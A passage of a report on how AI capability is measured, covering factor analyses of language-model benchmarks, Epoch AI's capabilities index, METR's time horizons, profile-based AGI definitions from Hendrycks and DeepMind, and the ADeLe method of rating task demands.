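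These figures probably overstate how well benchmarks agree on systems of similar strength. Some pairs of benchmarks shared only a few systems, and some benchmarks cover systems released years apart. One includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

### Factor analyses of language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many of the 3,862 language models they started with were slight variants of one another, and counting near-copies as separate systems can inflate correlations. They removed near-duplicates in several steps, the last of which compared the models' names and sizes, and kept 591. Two larger samples with looser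 rules for duplicates gave very similar results. However, models with different names can still be built from the same original model, so the 591 were probably less independent than 591 people would be.

The 12 tests were meant to cover four abilities from CHC theory: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. All 66 correlations between tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

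Ilić and Gignac tried several statistical models of these correlations. Their planned model, with four abilities under a general factor, produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.81 on an index where they wanted at least 0.95, and a two-factor model reached only 0.87. They settled on a bifactor model in which all 12 tests depend on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also depend on a second one. It also lets three pairs of tests correlate for reasons that neither factor explains. In this model the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96.

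Ilić and Gignac adjusted the model after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The strength of the general factor is less in doubt. By the earlier formula for the first eigenvalue, if 12 tests all correlated at 0.73, the first component would account for 75% of the variance, regardless of the model fitted afterwards.

Ilić and Gignac offer some reasons why this factor is stronger than *g* in people. Half of the tests had 300 or more items, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and longer tests contain less chance error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was lower, at 0.63, but still above the human range. The tests were also fairly similar, since none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow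 choice of tests may explain part of the gap.

The wide range of system sizes in the sample probably also raised the correlations, because general factor scores correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence, and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired through training. In earlier work, Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued that intelligence requires success on novel tasks, and that language models may so far have shown more achievement than intelligence. The distinction matters for the indifference of the indicator because, if the factor mostly reflects how much each system was trained on material like that in the benchmarks, it may be a poor guide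 to performance on a task unlike anything in the training data.

These were early results, and many of the systems were small. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 newer language models on ten harder benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks covered a range of tasks, including science questions, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions. They used *parallel analysis*, which keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size. One factor passed, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ran from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions written by experts, to 0.94 on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

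If the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't explain are unrelated, loadings of this size imply that two sets of five such benchmarks would correlate at about 0.94. But parallel analysis also suggested a single factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, even though a one-factor model fitted those data badly. Parallel analysis can indicate that one factor dominates without showing that the others are negligible.

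Haznitrama and colleagues regard the result as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten language models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which is consistent with the one-factor view. One of the tests was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the figure that completes a pattern. Its image version correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, an openly available model, got about 49% of the image puzzles right and GPT-5 got about 28%, compared with an average of 81% for people.

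This could be a real exception to the indifference of the indicator, but ten systems are too few to tell. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.09 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. Most of the ten also did worse on images than on text in all three tests, so the puzzles may have measured how well each system reads images more than how well it reasons.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when most systems have taken most of the tests. This is rare over long periods, because strong systems get nearly everything right on old benchmarks and weak ones get nearly everything wrong on new ones, so researchers stop running them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale that can compare systems even if they have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the original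 method. They assume that a system's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. A shallow slope means the items vary widely in difficulty, so scores climb slowly.

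Reversing the logistic function gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = αC − αD.

This is a one-factor model on a transformed scale, in which capability is the factor and α serves as the loading. The model has no term for the benchmark's subject.

An invented example shows how overlapping benchmarks put systems on the same scale. Systems P and S have never taken the same benchmark, but Q and R have taken both:

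| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| S | not tested | 88% | 4 |

To fix the scale, we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Its scores then give capabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 for P, Q and R. R scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals R's capability of 3. Q scores 12%, which transforms to about −2, so α(2 − 3) = −2 and the slope α is 2. S scores 88%, which transforms to about 2, so 2(C − 3) = 2 and its capability C is 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 2% for P on the hard benchmark and about 98% for S on the easy one.

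Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete score matrix. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because these overlap too little with the rest. They then chose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of resolving ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

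The public index stretches and shifts the scale to give larger numbers. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, at 141.96. The model scored 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

The best systems have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra was tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5, and that Fable 5.1 was tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166.

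An unchanged system's value can shift by a point or two when new scores are added, because all the values are fitted together. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's change to a method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Small gaps between leading systems still deserve little weight. In Epoch AI's table of frontier systems, for example, OpenAI's o1 has a value of 142.7 with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

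The main objection is that no single number can describe a system that is good at some things and bad at others. When Lee calculated separate indices by subject, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 also ranked above Astra on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2026). Someone choosing a system to write software would do better to look at the software scores.

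Ho and colleagues agree that capability is not really one number, but they wanted to see whether the simplest model, which uses one number, would be informative before trying anything more complicated. It predicted scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. There were clear exceptions, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis and found the same pattern as a weak second component.

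Their reply is strong for comparisons across years. If the software index has roughly the same units as the general one, Astra's three-point deficit equals less than three months of progress by the best systems. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is far larger, so specialisation barely affects that comparison, but it can easily decide the order of systems released in the same month.

Another objection is that the result depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any items, which is the grouping problem from the start of the report. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to use results on individual items, but these are unpublished for many benchmarks. To check how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, they dropped random sets of them 100 times. The median estimate of yearly progress was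 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also compared benchmarks whose results leading developers publicise with ones those developers don't report. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both checks support the indifference of the indicator for overall progress, although two sets of benchmarks could show the same trend and still rank particular systems differently.

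A value of 166 is also hard to interpret. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so a system at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give the scale a real-world reference point by adding human results, but few data exist on how people perform on these benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing a gap between scores with a familiar one, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or converting the index into the length of task that a system can complete.

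### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. A system's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using mostly software tasks.

METR times skilled people on the tasks, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

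chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the system's horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. The logarithms make every doubling of length count equally, so going from one minute to two has the same effect as going from one hour to two. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, a system would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success would be 15 minutes.

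The curve has the same form as the one behind the ECI, a logistic function of ability minus difficulty, but task difficulty comes from human working time instead of AI systems' scores. Adding or removing other systems therefore changes a system's ECI, at least slightly, but not its horizon. The horizon's unit, time, is also easier to understand than an index point.

The two scales agree quite well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the systems that had both and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. In minutes, the line is

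horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a later set of tasks, lists 3.5 and 214 minutes. Single benchmarks predicted horizons less well, with a median of 62%. According to Epoch AI, progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's measure.

Agreement between the ECI and METR's scale is some evidence for a common capability, though less than it might seem. Both rise steeply with release date, and any two measures that rise this way will correlate across several years of systems. The ECI's benchmarks also include a lot of programming, which is the main subject of METR's tasks.

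Time horizons differ greatly between domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimated them from other benchmarks. It found that systems of that period had horizons tens of times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning, although growth was similar in many of the domains. A task that takes a person two minutes with a mouse could be harder for these systems than an hour of programming. Human time is therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty within a domain but a poor one between domains, and a two-hour horizon means little unless one knows the kind of work.

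Critics object that METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues tried to address this by rating their tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals and changing circumstances. They found that systems did worse on the messier tasks, but found no sign of slower improvement on them. This helps to defend the trend, but the horizon itself could still be much shorter in an ordinary workplace.

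Recent systems have also begun to exceed the range that the tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%. If a system still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate.

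Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a system passes 80% of them. A steep curve through that point reaches 50% at 32 hours, while shallower ones reach it at 64 or 128 hours. Shorter tasks barely distinguish these curves, which predict success on 98%, 94% and 91% of four-hour tasks. In a set of 30 such tasks, that means about zero, two and three failures. One or two unlucky runs, or a couple of faulty tasks, could therefore double or halve the 50% estimate.

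Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to calibrate. To get a dependable average time for a week-long task, METR has to pay several skilled people for a week's work each.

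## The case for a profile of human abilities

A system's score on a single capability scale can rise a lot while the system still cannot do something that almost every adult can. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scale, but both models got zero on tests such as recalling a phone number two days after being given it. An index cannot measure an ability that none of its benchmarks covers, and an average can hide a failure that one of them detects.

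People who worry about such gaps prefer a *capability profile*, which reports a system's level on each of several abilities separately. They take the list of abilities from research on people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Hardly anyone denies that people have general intelligence, even though researchers disagree about what it is, so it seems reasonable to test machines for the abilities people have. Testing has also shown that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another, which is a reason to check each one separately.

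A profile of human abilities is better for finding gaps in a system than for certifying that the system is general. A system that cannot retain new information is less general than a person in that respect, whatever its other scores. But a system with full marks could still lack an ability that nobody put on the list. For example, a list based on factor analysis alone would probably leave out recognising familiar faces, because adults hardly differ in it.

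Taking the list of domains from psychology also fixes it before anyone tests a system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, considers this an advantage because nobody can then drop the domains in which a system does badly without declaring the change. Evaluators still have to adapt the tests to machines, choose the scoring weights and decide what counts as a pass, and the review says they should disclose these choices.

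### The ten domains and their tests

Hendrycks, McGrew and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They chose ten domains based on the broad abilities in CHC theory and gave each 10 points, so a system with all 100 points would be an AGI. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

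They published these scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
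| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after 48 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in one minute | 3 | 3 |
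| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten domains have equal weights, so the total is the arithmetic mean of the domain scores, each expressed as a percentage (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025).

To test a domain, Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into narrower abilities, many of which they match to narrow abilities in CHC theory. They split the domain's 10 points among these abilities and give sample questions for each, and for many they also name a published benchmark and a pass mark. Mathematics has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A system earns both arithmetic points if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, provided it has not memorised the answers. In science, it can earn 1 point with the top grade in the American Advanced Placement exams for one of physics, chemistry or biology, and 2 points with top grades in two of them.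 A third top grade adds nothing, because the aim is to check for a fair knowledge of science, not all of it.

The tests of on-the-spot reasoning are closer to those a psychologist would use. Four of the 10 points are for induction, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues also gave to language models. Hendrycks and colleagues use private sets of puzzles, each with a picture version and a word version. In each format, a system earns 1 point if it reaches the 50th percentile of human performance, or 2 if it reaches the 90th. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction and none for adaptation, where the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

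With these cut-offs, roughly half of the people in the comparison group would get no points for induction. A typical graduate would probably also lose points on multivariable calculus and competition geometry. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, not someone with a degree. So a system could fall well short of 100 and still match many well-educated adults.

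Pass marks also make the scores an uneven measure of progress. The test for hallucinations, or made-up facts, requires an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without a search engine. A system that cut its error rate from 60% to 6% would still fail, while one that went from 6% to 4% would pass.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately specified tasks instead of releasing a fixed benchmark. Testers can then use the best tests available at the time, and a developer cannot train a system on one known set of questions. But graders have to use their judgement, so two of them could reach different totals for the same system. A difference of a few points between systems would mean little unless the same people had graded both.

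### The zero for memory storage

The most striking result is the score of zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The tests include learning the names and hobbies of several fictional people, following a 3,000-word story, and memorising a set of 10 to 20 words. The tester typically asks about the material after 48 hours' worth of other activity. For the word set, the system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be correct. Other tests check whether, a week later, a system still follows a user's instructions, such as always signing formal emails in a certain way.

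These tests are especially hard for language models because the questions must come in a new session, with external tools such as web search switched off. A language model can use anything in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the conversation so far. Ordinary use does not change the model's parameters, so when a new session starts with an empty context window, the model no longer has access to what the user said in the old one unless someone supplies it again. A person who learns a name on Tuesday has no such break in memory before Thursday.

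The zero means that GPT-5 could not add to its knowledge through experience well enough to earn a point. It earned 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge, but all of that knowledge came from training.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues had no scores for models newer than GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original scores. The GPT-5 profile therefore describes AI in 2025 and does not show which gaps the top models in Epoch AI's 2026 rankings have closed.

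*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) concluded from the scores that AI was already halfway to AGI, with mostly ordinary research and engineering left to do. Khoja, who is also an author of the definition, put the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. However, a score of 57 is halfway only in points, and some points may be harder to gain than others. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 while the memory storage score stayed at 0, so the remaining points could come quickly or require a new method.

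### DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a second list of abilities, developed for Google DeepMind. The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models as well as mental tests. This wider evidence partly answers the worry about abilities that everyone shares. For example, a patient who can learn new skills but not new facts is evidence that these are separate kinds of learning, even if healthy people hardly differ in either.

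The framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. *Metacognition* is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is a guess. *Executive functions*, such as planning and holding back a habitual response, keep behaviour directed at a goal. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

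The two lists overlap a good deal but divide the abilities differently:

| Domain in *A Definition of AGI* | Closest faculties in DeepMind's framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory | DeepMind also includes specialist knowledge, such as law and medicine |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation | DeepMind adds reading and writing computer code |
| Mathematics | Memory, problem solving | Not a separate faculty for DeepMind |
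| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, executive functions, social cognition | DeepMind separates planning and social understanding from reasoning |
| Working memory | Memory, attention | DeepMind does not divide memory into short-term and long-term |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory | DeepMind separates acquiring information from keeping it |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory, executive functions | DeepMind places the ability to produce varied ideas under executive functions |
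| Visual processing | Perception | DeepMind leaves out making images, which people cannot do directly |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation | DeepMind separates hearing from speaking |
| Speed | None | DeepMind measures speed alongside every faculty |
| None | Metacognition | Not a separate domain in *A Definition of AGI* |

Two groups that started from research on people have therefore ended up with different sets of ten abilities. Both lists leave few well-known abilities out altogether, so neither is wrong, but the difference affects any count of how many abilities a system has. A system that could do everything except plan would lose 1 point out of 100 under the first scheme but have a serious weakness in one of ten faculties under the second.

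Burnell and colleagues propose measuring the faculties in three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and come from private sets that the system cannot have seen in training. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages form the system's profile.

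The people used for comparison should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. This is a lower and clearer standard than a "highly proficient" well-educated adult. It also makes scores easy to interpret, because a system at the 70th percentile for attention does better on the attention tasks than 70% of the sample.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would. Human abilities correlate positively, which raises the share to one in 11 if scores are normally distributed and the correlation between every two faculties is 0.5. A system could therefore fall below the median on some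 faculties and still be as evenly capable as most people.

Burnell and colleagues showed profiles of hypothetical systems because many of the tests did not yet exist. They found large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The contest invited new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions, and offered $200,000 in prizes. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June. Even a very good test would need results from a representative sample of people before it could be used to place a model on the human scale.

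### When the same test measures different things

Both lists face the objection that abilities that are separate in people may not be separate in machines. Psychologists distinguish reasoning from memory partly because people who are good at one are not always as good at the other. Machines are built differently and have a different history. Two human abilities might always improve together in language models because the same training data helps with both, and a single human ability might split into several.

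GPT-4 earned all 3 points for writing, which requires a decent essay, but not the single point for letters, which involves questions such as how many times "t" occurs in "tennessee". People who can write a good essay in English can nearly always count the letters in a word. GPT-4 could not do so reliably because language models receive text as *tokens*, chunks that often contain several letters. The letter question tests early reading in a child, but in GPT-4 it largely tested whether the model could recover the spelling of a token.

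Ilić and Gignac could not fit four CHC abilities under a general factor, which also counts against simply transferring the human scheme to AI. Their tests covered only part of CHC theory, though, so this is weak evidence about the full set of ten domains.

Psychologists have a version of the same problem when they compare groups of people. A word problem in English may test arithmetic in native speakers but partly test English in recent immigrants. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

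P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

In a factor model, this requires more than a similar pattern of correlations. The model's prediction for a test is

expected score = intercept + loading × ability,

where the intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is 0 on the chosen scale. If either the intercept or the loading differs between the groups, the same score can stand for different levels of ability.

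Suppose a tester teaches someone 20 facts about fictional people and asks the person to recall them two days later. Suppose also that people's ability to store new information runs from 0 to 10, and that the expected number of facts recalled is 2 × ability. Someone who recalls 18 facts then has an estimated ability of 9. The tester now teaches a language model the same facts and returns to the same conversation two days later. The facts are still in the context window, so the model copies all 20 correctly. Its intercept is 20 and its loading is 0, because its score would be the same however little it could store. Applying the human equation to its score would still give an estimated ability of 10.

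If the tester starts a new session instead, the model's score drops to 0 while the person's stays at 18. The two had passed the same items by different means, which the original scores did not show. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of substitution a "capability contortion", and their rule about new sessions is meant to prevent it. They also apply the term to models that search the web to make up for unreliable recall. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search if the system can go online.

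A rule like this can block only the shortcuts that testers know about. To check for unknown ones, statisticians compare people and models with similar total scores and look for items that are much harder for one group. They can also fit the factor model to each group and compare the loadings. This requires results from many models that differ in the ability, so it cannot work for memory storage while every model scores 0. Scores for two models are far too few to show whether the ten domains are distinct in machines, or whether the tests are invariant between machines and people.

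Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of the objection. They note that tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict how people do on many other mental tests, but say that this need not hold for AI systems. They therefore do not give reasoning extra weight or treat Raven's matrices as a measure of overall intelligence. This avoids assuming that human correlations all carry over to machines, but they still use the human division into ten domains. Someone who is agnostic about how abilities relate in machines should also be agnostic about where one ability ends and the next begins.

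Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. They expect that some human abilities will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, and they present their list as a starting point. This reply seems sufficient if a profile only records performance on the tested tasks, since an assistant that looks up a client's name in a file still produces the name.

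Testers usually want a few tasks to stand for many others, so it matters how a system completes them. A woman who can recall 18 facts about strangers after two days will probably also remember what a colleague told her at lunch, but an assistant that relies on a file can produce only what was saved there. Varied tasks, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, help expose such shortcuts because one that works in one format will often fail in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also suggests retesting. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow, he thinks the first score measured something temporary.

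Reynolds also proposes a measure of how stable a profile is. Testers change the conditions, for example by adding a delay or removing a tool, and correlate the system's ten new scores with its ten old ones. They average the correlations over all the changes, with a standard correction, and rescale the average r to between 0 and 1 using (1 + r) / 2. A value of 1 means that strengths and weaknesses kept their relative positions, so a system whose ten scores all fell by half would also get a 1. Testers could use the measure to detect that a memory score depended on a tool, but they have to report it beside the scores themselves.

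The two groups disagree more sharply about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools in their memory tests to measure what the model itself retains. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users get the complete product. They would give people the same tools to keep the comparison fair, though they admit that this can blur what a test measures. A model with a searchable archive of old conversations might score 0 for memory under the first set of rules and quite well under the second. The second result is more useful to someone choosing an assistant, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a model can learn from experience.

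### Equal weights

Even if the domains are right, combining their scores into a total requires weights. Reynolds objects that weighting all ten abilities equally is itself a strong claim about their importance. In his example, a system scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage, which gives it 9 points from the two domains. A system with the reverse scores would also get 9. He thinks the first system's defect is much more serious, because a slow system can still learn over time, while one that stores nothing cannot build on its experience.

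He suggests weights that combine two sources:

weight = λ × (share of *g* loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance).

The first share comes from how strongly each ability depends on *g* in people. The second is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on that ability. He would vary λ between 0.6 and 0.9 and report how much the total changes. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for working memory, 12% for reading and writing together, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed.

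These weights raise GPT-5's score on the published profiles from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30, widening the gap by about 4 points. They also work against Reynolds's own example, because memory storage now counts for 7 points instead of 10. A system that stores nothing therefore loses less than before, and only 1 point more than a system with no speed. Human *g* loadings give the most weight to reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, where GPT-5 was already strong.

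These weights also bring back the problem of invariance, because a loading estimated from differences among people may not apply to machines. Reynolds acknowledges this and offers the weights as a first guess, to be revised once researchers can weaken one ability in an AI system and see which others decline. He also recommends reporting the equal-weight total. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices, and that they chose them to prioritize breadth.

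Equal weighting also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Reynolds describes storage and retrieval as parts of one broad CHC ability, whereas *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* matches each to a separate broad ability. If we count them as one domain and average their scores, nine domains remain. GPT-5's total is then 61 and GPT-4's is 28, although neither model's abilities have changed. Merging tasks had the same effect on system B at the start of the report, but the effect here is much smaller.

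Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system with a total score of 90 could still have no memory storage. A profile removes the need to weight domains against each other, but the score for each domain still depends on how its parts are weighted. In memory retrieval, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly and none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts, yet the resulting 4 out of 10 looks like moderate ability.

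## The case for matching task demands to system levels

Neither a score of 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval nor a benchmark average is enough to predict which questions a system will get right. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only this average has to give every problem, easy or hard, that same chance of being answered correctly. Better predictions require knowing which abilities each problem demands and how much of each the system has.

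*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) measures task demands and system levels on the same scales. Its method is called *ADeLe*, short for "annotated demand levels". A *demand level* is how much of a given ability an item requires, on a fixed scale. Zhou and colleagues rate each item on 18 demands, have a system attempt the items, and find the level of each demand at which the system fails half the time. These 18 levels form the system's capability profile. A later version with many more checks appeared under the same title in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

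In their simplest example, a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They do not name the four abilities, so suppose they are social understanding, logic, everyday knowledge and arithmetic. The system exceeds the item's demands on the other three abilities, but the item requires logic at level 4 and the system's logic is at level 2. The system should therefore fail because of its logic. A system with the same profile but logic at level 5 should succeed, as should the original system on a version of the item that needs logic only at level 1.

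### Rating the items

Eleven of the 18 demands concern thinking skills, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five concern knowledge: everyday knowledge and knowledge of the formal, natural, applied and social sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, make an item harder without requiring more of any skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the web or in textbooks, where a system could have memorised it. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so it is close to METR's measure of task length. A system that gets 95% of easy sums right will pass an item made up of ten such sums only about 60% of the time if all ten must be right. Zhou and colleagues also record each item's *unguessability*, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

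For each demand, a written guide, or *rubric*, describes the levels from 0 to 5+, with three example items at each. Level 0 means that the item does not need the ability, and 5+ covers everything from 5 upwards. Zhou and colleagues wanted the levels to reflect how rare success is among people. At level l, a sample of 10ˡ people should have more than a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. If p is the share of people who can do so, the boundary is

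1 − (1 − p)^N = 0.95, where N = 10ˡ.

This gives about 26% of people at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 3 in 10,000 at level 4. The ratings do not seem to follow this strictly. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be level 4 for social understanding, yet most six-year-olds can answer it.

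Rating 16,108 items on 18 demands takes 289,944 ratings, so Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce them. To check its ratings, they had five people rate a sample of items separately and then agree on a level for each. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would show. GPT-4o's agreement with the group's consensus averaged 0.86, slightly above the 0.83 among the five people before they conferred. The index usually assumes that random ratings are spread evenly over the levels, so it gives high scores too easily for a demand like social understanding, where most items are at level 0 and a rater who always wrote 0 would look quite accurate.

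Single ratings can also be far off. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the five people rated the demand for applied-science knowledge 0, while GPT-4o rated it 4, perhaps because the people counted biology as a natural science.

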